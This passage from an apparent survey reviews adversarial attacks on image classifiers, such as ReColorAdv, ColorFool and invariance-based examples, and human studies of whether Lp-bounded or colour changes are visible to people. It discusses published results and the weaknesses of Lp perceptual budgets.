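In *Functional Adversarial Attacks*, Laidlaw and Feizi (2019) allowed more flexible colour changes but limited their size. Their attack, ReColorAdv, applies one function f to the colour of every pixel. Pixels that share a colour in the original still share one in the altered picture, so edges and shading largely survive. Laidlaw and Feizi argued that people are less likely to notice a large uniform change than a smaller one that differs from pixel to pixel.

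The attack lays a three-dimensional grid over the colour space and chooses a new colour for each grid point. For a colour that falls between grid points, it blends the changes at the eight surrounding points. Gradient search then adjusts the grid until the model makes a mistake. No colour may move more than a fixed amount along each axis, and a penalty similar to StAdv's penalty on uneven bending discourages neighbouring grid points from moving in different directions. When the grid was very fine along the lightness axis, the attack sometimes gave light and dark shades of one colour very different new colours, and could turn the light parts of a white car green and the dark parts purple. Laidlaw and Feizi used a coarser grid along that axis to prevent this.

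In RGB, each value could change by up to 0.1, which is about 25/255, or about three times the usual L∞ limit. Laidlaw and Feizi also ran the attack in CIELUV, where it was more effective and, in their example pictures, the changes were less visible. The RGB version sometimes produced bright green patches.

The table gives accuracy (%) on CIFAR-10 for networks trained in different ways. ReColorAdv uses CIELUV here, and the L∞ budget is 8/255. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training designed for changes to individual pixels.

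| Training | No attack | ReColorAdv | L∞ attack | ReColorAdv, L∞ and StAdv combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.2 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Against ReColorAdv | 88.7 | 45.8 | 5.7 | 0.2 |
| Against L∞ changes | 84.8 | 50.6 | 30.6 | 2.2 |
| TRADES | 84.4 | 59.2 | 53.6 | 5.7 |
| Against all three combined | 88.9 | 17.2 | 7.3 | 3.6 |

Training against L∞ changes protected the network from ReColorAdv slightly better than training against ReColorAdv itself. The results were different for rotations, where L∞ training gave little or no protection, and for Hosseini and Poovendran's hue shifts. This is probably because ReColorAdv moves each colour only a few times further than the L∞ budget allows, whereas a hue shift can turn a red pixel green, which moves two of its colour values across the entire range. L∞ training seems to help against colour changes moderately beyond its budget but fail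 against much larger ones.

Making the network ignore colour didn't help. A network that converted every picture to greyscale kept only 4.1% accuracy under ReColorAdv, which can also change lightness.

Laidlaw and Feizi proved that combining the two kinds of change lets an attacker make pictures that neither kind could produce alone. For example, suppose two grey pixels both have a value of 0.8, the colour function can darken the picture by up to 10%, and the pixel attack can move each value by up to 0.03. Darkening changes both values to 0.72, and the pixel attack can then raise the first to 0.75. The second pixel has moved by 0.08, which is too far for the pixel attack alone. The two pixels also now differ, which a single colour function could not achieve.

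To check visibility, they measured LPIPS, the distance based on a neural network's internal activations, and found that combining the attacks raised it only slightly or lowered it. This supports their claim only as far as LPIPS matches human perception of colour.

### Recolouring chosen regions

People have firm expectations about the colour of skin, grass and sky, but much weaker ones about the colour of a wall or a car. Two attacks use this to decide where to make the largest changes.

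Bhattad, Chong and colleagues (2019) introduced the cAdv attack in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*. It relies on an existing network that colours black-and-white pictures using hints, which are samples of the correct colour at a few points. The attack adjusts the hints and their positions until the recoloured picture fools the target model. According to *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples by Spatial Chroma-Shift* (2021), cAdv groups the picture's pixels by their CIELAB colours and alters the groups with relatively high entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The attack sets no Lp limit on the changes, which Bhattad and colleagues described as usually fairly substantial. Unlike most inventors of colour attacks, they asked online workers whether the results looked natural.

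Shamsabadi, Sanchez-Matilla and Cavallaro (2019), in *ColorFool*, relied on object categories instead. Their attack works in four steps:

- A segmentation network divides the picture into regions and identifies people, vegetation, sky and water as sensitive.
- The attack converts the picture to CIELAB and leaves lightness alone.
- It shifts a* and b* in each sensitive region within limits that depend on the region's existing colours and category. In the other regions, it may use the full range.
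- It puts the regions back together and tests the model, repeating with new random shifts until the model makes a mistake or the attempts run out.

Because the colours change smoothly across whole regions, these pictures lack the fine-grained noise that many defences look for. According to *Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of attacks, ColorFool withstands defences based on filtering and on adversarial training.

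Shamsabadi and colleagues called for changes to be "unnoticeable", which they defined as keeping the shape and arrangement of objects and making the colours look natural. A blue wall repainted yellow would meet this definition, although anyone comparing the two pictures would see the difference. They criticised the earlier hue shifts, saying that even small variations could produce large, perceptible distortions. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2021) then wrote in *Demiguise Attack* that people could easily notice the changes made by both ColorFool and the hue shifts. Like nearly everyone else who had judged these pictures, they were promoting a rival method.

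### Minimising the perceived colour difference

Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *Towards Large yet Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations with Perceptual Color Distance*, aimed for changes that people really cannot see. They took Carlini and Wagner's attack, which searches for a wrong label at the smallest L2 distance, and replaced that distance with

C₂ = √( ΔE₁² + ΔE₂² + … + ΔE_N² )

where ΔE is the CIEDE2000 difference at each of the N pixels. The search can now make large RGB changes where they add little to the perceived difference, such as raising the red value of a vivid blue.

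Both attacks succeeded every time. With the largest search budget, the sizes of their changes were:

| Attack | L2 | L∞ (in 255ths) | C₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | 0.41 | 3.74 | 54.17 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 0.56 | 6.58 | 33.00 |

The new attack made larger changes in RGB, with an L∞ distance 76% greater, but reduced the total perceived colour difference by 39%. If the pictures are 299 by 299 pixels, the root-mean-square difference per pixel falls from 0.18 to 0.11. Both figures are far below the visibility threshold of 1, so the change to a typical pixel was already too small to see under the old attack, and any visible benefit must come from the few pixels that changed most. The more practical gain was a stronger attack. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) reports that allowing for colour perception let the attacker cause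 more confident wrong answers and fool other models more often, without making the changes easier to see.

CIEDE2000 corrects how Lp distance compares two colours, but it still compares images pixel by pixel. If the black and white stripes from the previous section shift by one pixel, every pixel changes by 100, the full difference between black and white. Noise in a clear sky also counts the same as noise hidden in gravel if the colours change by the same amounts.

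Colour-aware changes can also score worse on conventional measures. In *Anti-I2V*, Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) altered photographs to stop video generators from animating them, partly by changing a* and b*. They say people notice such changes less, but the changes can score worse on measures that emphasise pixel differences. Of six methods, theirs had the lowest structural similarity score (0.80, against 0.82 to 0.86 for the others) and the second-lowest signal-to-noise ratio. However, the comparison used only automated scores, and the method also altered the pictures' spatial frequencies, so the figures can't show that the colour changes were less visible.

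### Asking people whether a picture looks altered

In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) report the largest test on people. They reviewed papers on attacks without Lp limits and found that many didn't assess how the pictures looked, others used only automated scores, and the studies with human raters were too weak statistically to settle the matter. They applied SCOOTER, their standard procedure for testing such attacks, to six of them.

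Three of the attacks change colours: Hosseini and Poovendran's hue and saturation shift, cAdv, and *Natural Color Fool* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), which recolours each region using a library of realistic colour distributions taken from other photographs. The other three (DiffAttack, AdvPP and ACA) generate a new version of the whole picture using diffusion models, the kind of AI model behind many image generators. All six had to fool a network trained to resist L∞ changes of up to 4/255. The attacks started from 2,966 ImageNet photographs that the experimenters had checked for watermarks, filters and other signs of editing.

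The 346 participants worked online at desktop or laptop computers. To take part, they had to pass a colour-vision test and show that they understood the task by picking the edited picture in at least five of six pairs. Each then rated 50 untouched photographs and 50 pictures altered by one attack, mixed together and shown one at a time, on a scale from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). Under the instructions, unusual or unnatural colouring counted as a modification, as did greyscale conversion and social-media filters.

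Fazlija and colleagues counted an attack as imperceptible if the average ratings for altered and untouched pictures were within 0.2 points of each other. They chose this margin after seeing how much the ratings of untouched pictures varied between random groups of 50 participants.

| Attack | Success against the network | Average rating, altered | Average rating, untouched | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
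| Hue and saturation shift | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| cAdv | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| Natural Color Fool | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |
| DiffAttack | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| AdvPP | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| ACA | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |

None of the attacks came close to passing the equivalence test. Failing it doesn't by itself prove that two sets of pictures look different, but even the smallest gap was more than five times the permitted margin. The oldest and simplest colour attack was the hardest to spot. It mostly gave pictures a subtle greyish tint, while cAdv left distinct patches of colour and Natural Color Fool often coloured the whole picture strongly.

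Natural Color Fool fooled the network most often and people least, yet it had the best overall score on eight automated measures of image quality. Fazlija and colleagues also compared 15 measures with people's ratings picture by picture. For Natural Color Fool, the best of the 15 had a rank correlation of only 0.15, where 1 means perfect agreement on the order. Someone designing an attack who relied on these scores could easily have believed the pictures looked untouched.

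The choice of network probably made the changes more obvious. Fazlija and colleagues noticed that their cAdv and Natural Color Fool pictures looked more heavily altered than the examples in the original papers. They suggested that the original teams may have picked flattering examples, or that an attack may need bigger changes to fool a robust network than an ordinary one. SCOOTER also didn't test ColorFool, ReColorAdv or the attack by Zhao and colleagues. The last two limit or minimise colour changes, so they have a better chance of going unnoticed than the three colour attacks in the study.

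### Noticed but harmless

SCOOTER's participants knew that some pictures were altered and looked for signs of it without seeing the originals. People comparing the pictures side by side should find the changes even easier to detect. The study therefore rules out the claim that the three colour attacks it tested make indistinguishable changes, at least against a robust network. It is also strong evidence against the weaker claim that the altered pictures look natural.

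The study provides much less evidence about whether anyone would care. Someone scrolling through photographs might take a strange tint for a filter or bad lighting, but SCOOTER's instructions told participants to count a filter as a modification. An attacker who has to get past a suspicious inspector should worry about these ratings, but one who uploads pictures to an automated system may not need to, although software can also flag altered pictures. When Fazlija and colleagues gave similar instructions to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model since replaced by newer ones, it rated 89% to 95% of the colour-altered pictures as modified.

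Participants also didn't say what the pictures showed, so the study doesn't test whether the changes preserve labels. They probably do for CIFAR-10, because people tend to recognise objects by shape and its ten classes, such as frog, ship and truck, don't depend on colour. This is less certain for ImageNet, which has separate classes for red foxes and grey foxes. The picture that Fazlija and colleagues use to illustrate all six attacks belongs to the class "green lizard". If a hue shift turns that lizard brown, a model that changes its prediction may be correct.

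## Can an image change little in Lp distance and still look different?

A rotated photograph can look the same as the original and still fall far outside an Lp budget, so a small Lp distance is not necessary for two pictures to look alike. It may not be sufficient either, if an attacker can change what people see while staying within the budget. To test this, Sharif and colleagues tried to make pictures that did so and asked people to label them.

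### Pictures designed to mislead people

Sharif and colleagues recruited 399 people in the United States through an online platform and ran one study each for L0, L2 and L∞. Every participant labelled 25 pictures, choosing from ten labels each time, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. In each study, separate groups saw different versions of the same pictures:

- the originals
- ordinary adversarial examples, made only to fool a network
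- pictures changed by a similar distance but designed to mislead people as well as the network

The attacks targeted two networks that Mądry and colleagues had adversarially trained, one for MNIST digits and one for CIFAR-10 photographs.

The L0 study used 75 digits. An existing attack, which targets the pixels that most influence the network's answer, fooled the network on 68 of them and changed 4.9% of the pixels on average. To mislead people, a member of the team opened each digit in an image editor and changed as few pixels as possible until it looked like a different digit and the network also got it wrong. These edits changed 4.5% of the pixels on average, or about 35 out of 784.

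The L2 and L∞ studies each used 100 photographs. An algorithm made both altered versions of each photograph using the structural similarity index (SSIM), a score that compares the local brightness, contrast and pattern of two pictures. For the ordinary attacks, it favoured changes that kept SSIM high. To mislead people, it favoured changes that made SSIM low while staying at the same Lp distance.

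The table shows how often participants chose the original label, in per cent.

| Distance | Size of change | Originals | Ordinary attacks | Designed to mislead people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 (digits) | 4.5% to 4.9% of pixels | 95 | 97 | 3 |
| L2 (photographs) | 6 | 93 | 89 | 57 |
| L∞ (photographs) | 0.1 | 91 | 79 | 36 |

Random guessing would give 10%, so a score of 3% means that people saw a different digit. They were nearly as confident as the people who saw the originals, with an average rating of 4.19 compared with 4.47. For the photographs, average confidence fell from more than 4.3 to about 3, which suggests that many participants were unsure what they saw. Both results show that a small distance does not guarantee a similar appearance, but the correct answer for the model changes only when people confidently give the picture a new label.

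These studies show that images within the allowed Lp distance can mislead people, but not that attacks often produce such images. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary attack searches for images that fool a network and may never find one that also misleads people.

### Were the budgets too large?

The L∞ budget of 0.1 had a precedent in the work of Goodfellow and colleagues, but later researchers settled on a smaller one. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) describes 8/255, about a third of that, as the most common choice for CIFAR images. At 0.1, even ordinary attacks, which were not designed to mislead people, lowered people's accuracy from 91% to 79%, so the budget was too large even for those attacks.

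The L2 budget was also large. Sharif and colleagues found no accepted limit in the literature and chose 6 by experiment. A change of that size moves a typical colour value in a CIFAR-10 picture by about 28/255. By comparison, an L∞ budget of 8/255 allows an L2 distance of at most 1.74. The objection is weaker for L0, because the hand-edited digits differed from the originals in slightly fewer pixels than the ordinary adversarial examples.

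Sharif and colleagues accepted that lower budgets might make it impossible to mislead people, but replied that such budgets might also rule out real attacks, such as the ordinary ones in their own studies. This is partly right. A standard attack with a budget of 8/255 fails on nearly half of the test pictures against the CIFAR-10 network they used. But Salvatore and colleagues report that the same budget is enough to reduce an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to zero. A defender can therefore adopt the smaller budget and still have real attacks to worry about, and the photograph studies can't show whether people would be misled at 8/255.

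### Changing the digit but not the model's answer

An attacker can also exploit the fault directly, by changing what a picture shows while the model's answer stays the same. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, call the result an invariance-based adversarial example. If f is the model's label and g is the label people give, then x′ is an invariance-based adversarial example of a correctly labelled picture x when

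f(x′) = f(x), g(x′) ≠ g(x) and the distance from x to x′ is at most ε

People must also recognise x′ as something, so scribbling over a digit until nobody can read it doesn't count.

Robustness can make this problem worse. In the extreme case, a model that gives the same answer to every picture is perfectly robust, but it also misses every change that matters. Jacobsen and colleagues give a more realistic example of a digit classifier that first turns every pixel pure black or pure white, using a cut-off of 0.5. Few changes smaller than 0.5 affect this classifier. But if someone turns a 1 into a 4 by adding grey strokes that fall just below the cut-off, the classifier deletes the strokes and still labels the image a 1.

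Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, automated the search for such pictures on MNIST. To turn an 8 into another digit with few changed pixels, their L0 method works as follows:

- It takes every training digit that is not an 8 and makes many copies, rotated by up to 20 degrees, shifted by up to 6 pixels, slanted by up to 20% or resized by up to 50%.
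- It picks the copy that differs from the 8 in the fewest pixels, such as a 3 that lines up well with it.
- It marks the pixels that differ by more than half the range and groups them into regions.
- It tries every combination of these regions, because some of the differences are irrelevant to which digit people see.
- It uses a generative model of handwritten digits to score the candidates and keeps the one that looks most like a real digit of the new class.

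The last two steps halve the number of changed pixels on average. Successful pictures differed from the originals in about 26 of 784 pixels. The simpler L∞ method moves every pixel towards a suitable digit of another class, as far as the budget allows. Tramèr and colleagues also edited 50 digits by hand.

Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and untouched digits. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of those who saw the picture gave it the same new label.

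| Attack | Pictures that people relabelled |
|---|---|
| L0, automated | 55% |
| L∞ of 0.3, automated | 21% |
| L∞ of 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| L∞ of 0.4, automated | 37% |
| L∞ of 0.4, by hand | 88% |

The L0 figure may be slightly too high. Tramèr and colleagues also report that people kept the old label on 34 of the 100 pictures and reached no agreement on 18, which leaves only 48 pictures.

Tramèr and colleagues tested another team's network with certified robustness, which is proven to label at least 87% of the MNIST test digits correctly under any L∞ change of up to 0.4. On their 100 automatically altered pictures at that limit, the network returned the original label for 96 but matched people's labels for only 63. On the pictures they had edited by hand, it matched people's labels 12% of the time, close to random guessing. The proof is correct, but it guarantees that the network keeps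 the original label, and many of the altered pictures showed a different digit.

### Does robust training cause the problem?

Tramèr and colleagues compared several networks on the pictures that people had relabelled. The table shows the percentage of these pictures to which each network gave the new label. Binary-ABS is a defence that first turns every pixel black or white.

| Network | L0 | L∞ of 0.3 | L∞ of 0.4 |
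|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 80 | 33 | 51 |
| Adversarial training, L∞ of 0.3 | 56 | 0 | 16 |
| Binary-ABS | 47 | 0 | 8 |

The ordinary network agreed with people most often. Binary-ABS had a reported robust accuracy of 60% at an L∞ budget of 0.4, yet it gave the new label for only 8% of the relabelled pictures at that budget. (The adversarially trained network was built to resist L∞ changes of up to 0.3, so its other two scores are not failures within its threat model.)

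The size of the gap depends on the choice of undefended network. In Jacobsen and colleagues' earlier experiment, the undefended network also scored 0% on the L∞ pictures, no better than most of the robust ones, and 54% on the L0 pictures. Stronger evidence comes from a series of networks that Tramèr and colleagues trained with budgets between 0 and 0.4. The larger the training budget, the less often the network agreed with people. Even a network trained with a budget of 0.2 did worse than an undefended one on pictures altered by 0.3 or more.

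A network can ignore the difference between two digits and still do well on the test set because MNIST contains tidy, centred digits and nothing like the altered ones. Tramèr and colleagues illustrate the problem with a simplified dataset in which each input contains two important numbers. The first is +½ or −½, and its sign is the true label. The second is +1 or −1, and it has the same sign as the first in almost every example because whoever collected the data removed the unusual cases. A model that uses only the second number will be almost always right on the test data, and no L∞ change smaller than 1 can alter its answer. But a change of slightly more than ½ to the first number reverses the true label without changing the model's answer.

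Something similar happens with real digits. The number of bright pixels should have little to do with whether a digit is an 8, but in MNIST it is a fairly good clue, even after L∞ changes of 0.4. Adding small rotations and shifts during training makes such clues less reliable. Networks trained this way agreed with people more often, although those trained with large perturbation limits still did worse than an undefended network.

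### One radius for every picture

Tramèr and colleagues argue that no choice of budget can work if the distance doesn't match human judgement. Suppose r is the distance from a photograph of a dog to the nearest picture that people would label as something else. The same photograph with the dog shifted slightly to one side may be further away than r. Training with a budget below r won't protect the model against the shifted dog, but training with a budget above r will teach it to apply the label "dog" to a picture that no longer shows one.

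An image can look different after a small change in L2 distance if the change replaces a small object. With colour values scaled from 0 to 1, painting over an object of 10 by 10 pixels produces an L2 distance of at most √300, or about 17.3, however large the rest of the picture is. Faint noise can produce the same distance, since changing every colour value in a picture of 224 by 224 pixels by about 11/255 also gives 17.3. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple at an L2 distance of 19, and a hermit crab with a strawberry at 22. Random noise of the same size left both animals plainly visible. A model robust to all changes within an L2 distance of 22 would have to label the picture "hermit crab" both with the noise added and with the strawberry in the crab's place.

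An L∞ limit rules out painting over an object in strong colours but allows faint patterns across the whole picture. Tramèr and colleagues cite an experiment in which a patterned change of 16/255 made a picture of a cat look like a print on a shower curtain, which is also an ImageNet class. A random change of the same size does not have this effect.

The value of r also varies from picture to picture. Jacobsen and colleagues found that some pairs of digits are easier to turn into each other than other pairs, and concluded that it may be difficult to set one radius for a whole dataset. A radius small enough for the most easily changed digits would exclude many harmless changes to the rest. Sharif and colleagues suggested a separate threshold for each picture, but said this would require either inventing an automatic way to set it or asking people about every picture. Separate thresholds would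 deal with variation between pictures, but not with the problem of the dog, which arises within a single picture.

Tramèr and colleagues also proved that a distance that fully agrees with human labels would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier. Full agreement means that every picture is closer to all pictures with the same label than to any picture with a different label. With such a distance, one could classify perfectly by storing one example of each class and giving each new picture the label of the nearest example. This requirement is very strict, because two photographs of completely different dogs must be closer together than a photograph of a dog and a slightly altered version that people would call a cat. The proof doesn't rule out a distance that does better than Lp for small changes.

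### Misread pictures at the standard budget

Changes of 0.3 or 0.4 are easy to see, and MNIST is unusually simple. Tramèr and colleagues used MNIST because it was the only dataset on which anyone had trained networks to resist such large changes. They expected the same conflict to appear on other datasets once networks became robust enough.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, found signs that an image can change little in Lp distance and still look different. They tested this on CIFAR-10 at the standard L∞ budget of 8/255, using a large network trained on hundreds of millions of pictures, most of them synthetic. The network correctly labelled 93.7% of unaltered test pictures and 73.7% of pictures under AutoAttack, a standard set of four strong attacks. The AutoAttack result was a record at the time,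 but the network still misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 altered pictures.

Bartoldson and colleagues had three team members and GPT-4 label all 2,629 pictures and mark each answer as high or low confidence. They counted a picture as valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this fairly lenient rule, 727 pictures were invalid. About 39% of these were deceptive, meaning that most of the people gave the same wrong label as the network. The others were ambiguous and showed no clear object.

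A deceptive picture counts as an error for the network even though the network gives it the same label as people do. If people labelled all the other 7,371 pictures correctly, their average accuracy on the attacked test set would be 90.46%. The team's separate projections of how robust accuracy rises with larger networks and more training data levelled off at about the same figure. When they removed the invalid pictures from the test, the network's score rose from 73.7% to 79.5%, and the estimate for people rose to 96.5%.

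This is the most direct answer to the complaint that Sharif and colleagues used budgets that were too large, but it comes from only three people, all members of the team. The pictures are also tiny, and some were probably hard to read before the attack. On average, the three labelled about 64% of the altered pictures correctly. They did better on the originals, but still scored below 90%. Each person's accuracy fell by at least 21%, though, so the attack itself made many pictures harder to recognise. Preliminary results suggested that the attacks used during adversarial training can also produce invalid pictures, in which case the network learns some wrong labels.

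### Robust networks find the changes that people notice

An attack on an ordinary network usually adds what looks like faint noise, so how different the image looks may depend as much on the network attacked as on the L2 budget, the maximum L2 distance allowed. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, tested this on 224-pixel photographs from nine groups of ImageNet classes, such as dogs, birds and crabs. They used ordinary and adversarially trained networks to find adversarial changes within the same L2 budgets, then showed each picture to online participants for 200 milliseconds and asked which of the nine categories it showed.

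Changes found with an ordinary network had almost no effect on people. With a robust network and an L2 budget of 30, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original category. When the attack targeted a particular new category, people chose that category 60% of the time, compared with about 11% for random guessing. Blending in part of a real picture from the new category, within the same budget, had no such effect. Gaziv and colleagues estimated that people's answers are stable under random changes of up to 30, so the effect depended on the direction of the change.

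This is probably because most faint noise doesn't affect a robust network. To change its classification, an attack has to add something closer to a real feature of the new object, such as a beak or a patch of fur, and people respond to such features too. Adversarial training may therefore make its own Lp budget less suitable for limiting visible change, because as the network improves, the attacks that still work become more likely to change what people see.

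An L2 distance of 30 is less than a quarter of the typical distance between two ImageNet pictures, which is about 130. But it is well above the usual budgets, since an L∞ budget of 8/255 allows an L2 distance of at most 12.2 in a picture of this size. The most effective network began to influence people's choices within that limit, with more than 10% choosing the intended category at a distance of about 9. But most people gave a different answer only after much larger changes.

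The short exposure was probably not the main reason for the effect, because viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference. Offering only nine answers may have exaggerated it. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) examined earlier reports that people and networks agree about adversarial images, and found that the agreement was weak and varied greatly between people and images. Participants seemed to be making educated guesses from superficial features such as colour and from the short list of answers, and agreement fell to nearly chance when the experimenters controlled for these factors. A list of nine categories might encourage such guesses about the new label, but guessing less easily explains why people stopped choosing the original label, which was always on the list.

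### Small biases that leave the label intact

Changes found with mostly ordinary networks can still influence people, though much less. Elsayed and colleagues showed people pictures with changes of 32/255 for about 63 milliseconds. To rule out the possibility that the changes simply spoiled the image, they turned the pattern of changes upside down before adding it to some of the pictures. The upside-down pattern was just as strong but no longer lined up with the object, and people made fewer mistakes with it. In another test, where neither of the two available labels was correct, people chose the attack's target label more often than chance.

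Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, report an experiment of the same design, also with 38 participants. The correctly aligned changes raised the error rate by between 4 and 9 percentage points compared with the upside-down ones, a difference of about two-thirds of a standard deviation (Cohen's d of 0.66). Some of the effect remained when 50 other people had unlimited time to tell cats from dogs. They made errors on 13.5% of the pictures with aligned changes and 8.9% of those with upside-down ones. Veerabadran and colleagues note that the changes may have covered up some useful details, which would explain part of the difference.

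They then tested L∞ changes of 2/255 to 16/255, a range that includes the standard budget. Participants saw two altered versions of the same picture side by side, with no time limit, and had to say which looked more like a particular object. In one experiment with 389 people, both pictures might show an omelette, one altered so that networks would call it a cat and the other altered towards a different class. People asked which omelette looks more like a cat have no reason to prefer either version unless the changes affect them.

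At a budget of 2/255, people chose the version the attack favoured 52% of the time, against 50% for guessing. A neural network that the attackers had not used to design the changes chose it 85.3% of the time. The effect on people was small (a Cohen's d of about 0.2) but statistically reliable, and it grew with the budget. Averaged over all four budgets, people chose the favoured version about 56% of the time.

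These experiments show that changes within the usual budget can have some effect on what people see, but not that they alter labels. When participants had to name the object in a single altered picture, they made relatively few errors even at 16/255, so a budget of 8/255 is a reasonable guarantee that the label stays the same for changes designed with networks like these. Bartoldson and colleagues found more changed labels at 8/255 because they attacked a very robust network and used much smaller pictures.

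### Constant answers do not make human judgements

A model that gives the same answer throughout the budget around every training picture may still classify other pictures differently from people. Salvatore and colleagues started from random noise and adjusted it until a network assigned it to a given class, such as cat, with at least 90% confidence. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, these pictures varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, while real photographs of a class varied in only 10 to 20. The figure was lower for more robust networks, but even the most robust ones confidently classified a vast range of pictures that people would not recognise as the class.

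Classifiers learn to tell cats from trucks, not from meaningless patterns, so noise is an unusual test. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used pictures with recognisable shapes instead. They tested four ImageNet networks trained to resist L∞ changes of up to 4/255. An image generator produced 1,008 pictures, each designed to make two of the networks confidently choose different labels. Sixty people then chose between the same two labels, with ten people judging each picture.

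On pictures designed to exploit their weaknesses, the four networks matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, about the same as chance. The majority vote of the other participants predicted a person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. Because the pictures were designed this way, the scores are weak evidence of how the networks would do on everyday photographs. But 17 other robust networks that weren't used to make the pictures also matched individual people's choices less often (67.3%) than people agreed with one another (81.3%).

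The pictures could lie outside the budget around every real photograph, and adversarial training gives a network no direct guidance there. The networks had therefore not failed at what they were trained to do. Among the 17 networks, those with higher robust accuracy did not agree with people more often than the others.

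## Would another norm or threshold match what people notice?

Most of the experiments so far used one of the three standard norms, often with one budget for a whole dataset. Lp distance might match human vision better with a different p, or with a separate budget for each picture. Sen and colleagues designed an experiment that tests both possibilities together.

### Testing every norm at once

The hypothesis is that, for some value of p, every picture x has its own threshold of visibility, r(x). Nobody knows p or r(x) in advance, and p could be any positive number, so testing values one by one would never show whether the hypothesis is true.

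Sen and colleagues got around this by using simple changes. Each change shifts s colour values by the same amount a and leaves the rest unchanged. The shifted values go up if they start in the lower half of the range and down otherwise, so they all stay within it. The Lp distance is then a × s^(1/p).

Suppose two changes to the same picture each move s values, but in different places. The experimenter strengthens each change until people just notice it, at amounts a₁ and a₂. If the hypothesis is true, both changes have then reached the picture's threshold:

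a₁ × s^(1/p) = r(x) = a₂ × s^(1/p)

Dividing by s^(1/p) leaves a₁ = a₂, so under the hypothesis the two changes should become visible at the same amount, whatever p and r(x) are. If they don't, the hypothesis is false for every p, even with a separate threshold for each picture.

The test also covers formulas outside the Lp family, such as L2 plus L∞. Both changes contain the same sizes in a different arrangement, so any formula that uses only the sizes gives them the same distance.

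A second prediction is that a change affecting more values should become visible when each value moves by a smaller amount, since a = r(x) / s^(1/p).

### What the participants noticed

Sen and colleagues used photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat, each 299 by 299 pixels, and changed each in ten ways. Eight were simple changes of the kind just described, which altered anywhere from a single red value to all 268,203 values in the picture. The other two were patterns produced by standard attacks.

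Participants saw the original photograph, then pressed a key to strengthen the change one step at a time. For the simple changes, each step moved the affected values by 1/255. Participants could also step backwards, and they submitted the picture when it first looked different from the original. If they saw no difference at 128 steps, they could give up, as many did when only one red value changed.

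The experiment had 68 online participants. In four of the 34 trials, the picture suddenly became very noisy at step 20 to test whether participants were paying attention. Sen and colleagues kept only the 42 people who stopped within two steps of that point all four times.

The clearest result came from the cat picture. The median participant noticed a change to 288 red values at 62/255 when the values were scattered across the picture, and at 37/255 when they were around the eyes. A difference this large would arise by chance about once in 100,000 experiments if the two changes were equally visible.

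There were two more contradictions with the panda image. For each of four changes, the table shows the median amount at which people noticed it and the L2 and L3 distances calculated from that median, measured in steps of 1/255.

| Change to the panda | Values changed | Amount (also L∞) | L2 | L3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three colours of 96 scattered pixels | 288 | 31 | 526 | 205 |
| 288 scattered red values | 288 | 57.5 | 976 | 380 |
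| Central square, 101 by 101 pixels | 30,603 | 6 | 1,050 | 188 |
| Whole picture | 268,203 | 9.5 | 4,920 | 613 |

The first two changes affected the same number of values, but people noticed one at about half the amount of the other. The last two contradict the second prediction. The change to the whole picture affected almost nine times as many values as the change to the square, but it had to be stronger before people noticed it. Sen and colleagues suggest that the panda's black and white fur made the edge of the square stand out.

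The results for this one photograph show both faults of the usual L∞ budget of 8/255. At least half the participants noticed the square at 6/255 or less, which is within the budget. But the typical participant didn't notice the scattered red values until they had changed by about seven times the budget.

The experiment used only three photographs, all of animals, so it can't show how large the differences usually are. Participants used their own screens and had to remember the original, although they could return to it by stepping back. A real inspector may never see the original, and someone with both pictures side by side might notice smaller changes. Each person also decided what counted as "just noticeable", so a cautious participant would submit a stronger change. These problems make the exact thresholds uncertain, but they are less likely to explain the differences between changes,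 because the same people judged all of them in the same way.

### Other measures fail too, and the 3-norm fails least

Sen and colleagues then checked whether three other measures stayed constant at the point where people noticed a change:

- Earth mover's distance is the least work needed to turn one picture's distribution of values into the other's. For the cat, it was far larger for a change to the whole picture than for a change to a small rectangle.
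- SSIM, the structural similarity index, gave different results for a change to the whole panda and for one of the attack patterns.
- The distance between a network's internal features, taken from the last hidden layer of the Inception V3 classifier, had a median of 1.8 for scattered red values in the macaw and 13.6 for an attack pattern.

The third failure probably happens because attacks search for changes that disturb a network's features as much as possible, so the features can change a lot before a person sees any difference.

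To find the least bad measure, Sen and colleagues divided each distance by the distance from the original photograph to a solid black picture, which put the measures on roughly the same scale. They then calculated how much each measure varied across all the just-noticeable pictures, and the L3 distance, or 3-norm, varied least. The panda figures above are consistent with this. The largest threshold is about 285 times the smallest under L1, more than nine times under L2 and L∞, and 3.3 times under L3. L3 is a better approximation than the usual norms, but an L3 budget that is right for one change could still be wrong by a factor of three for another.

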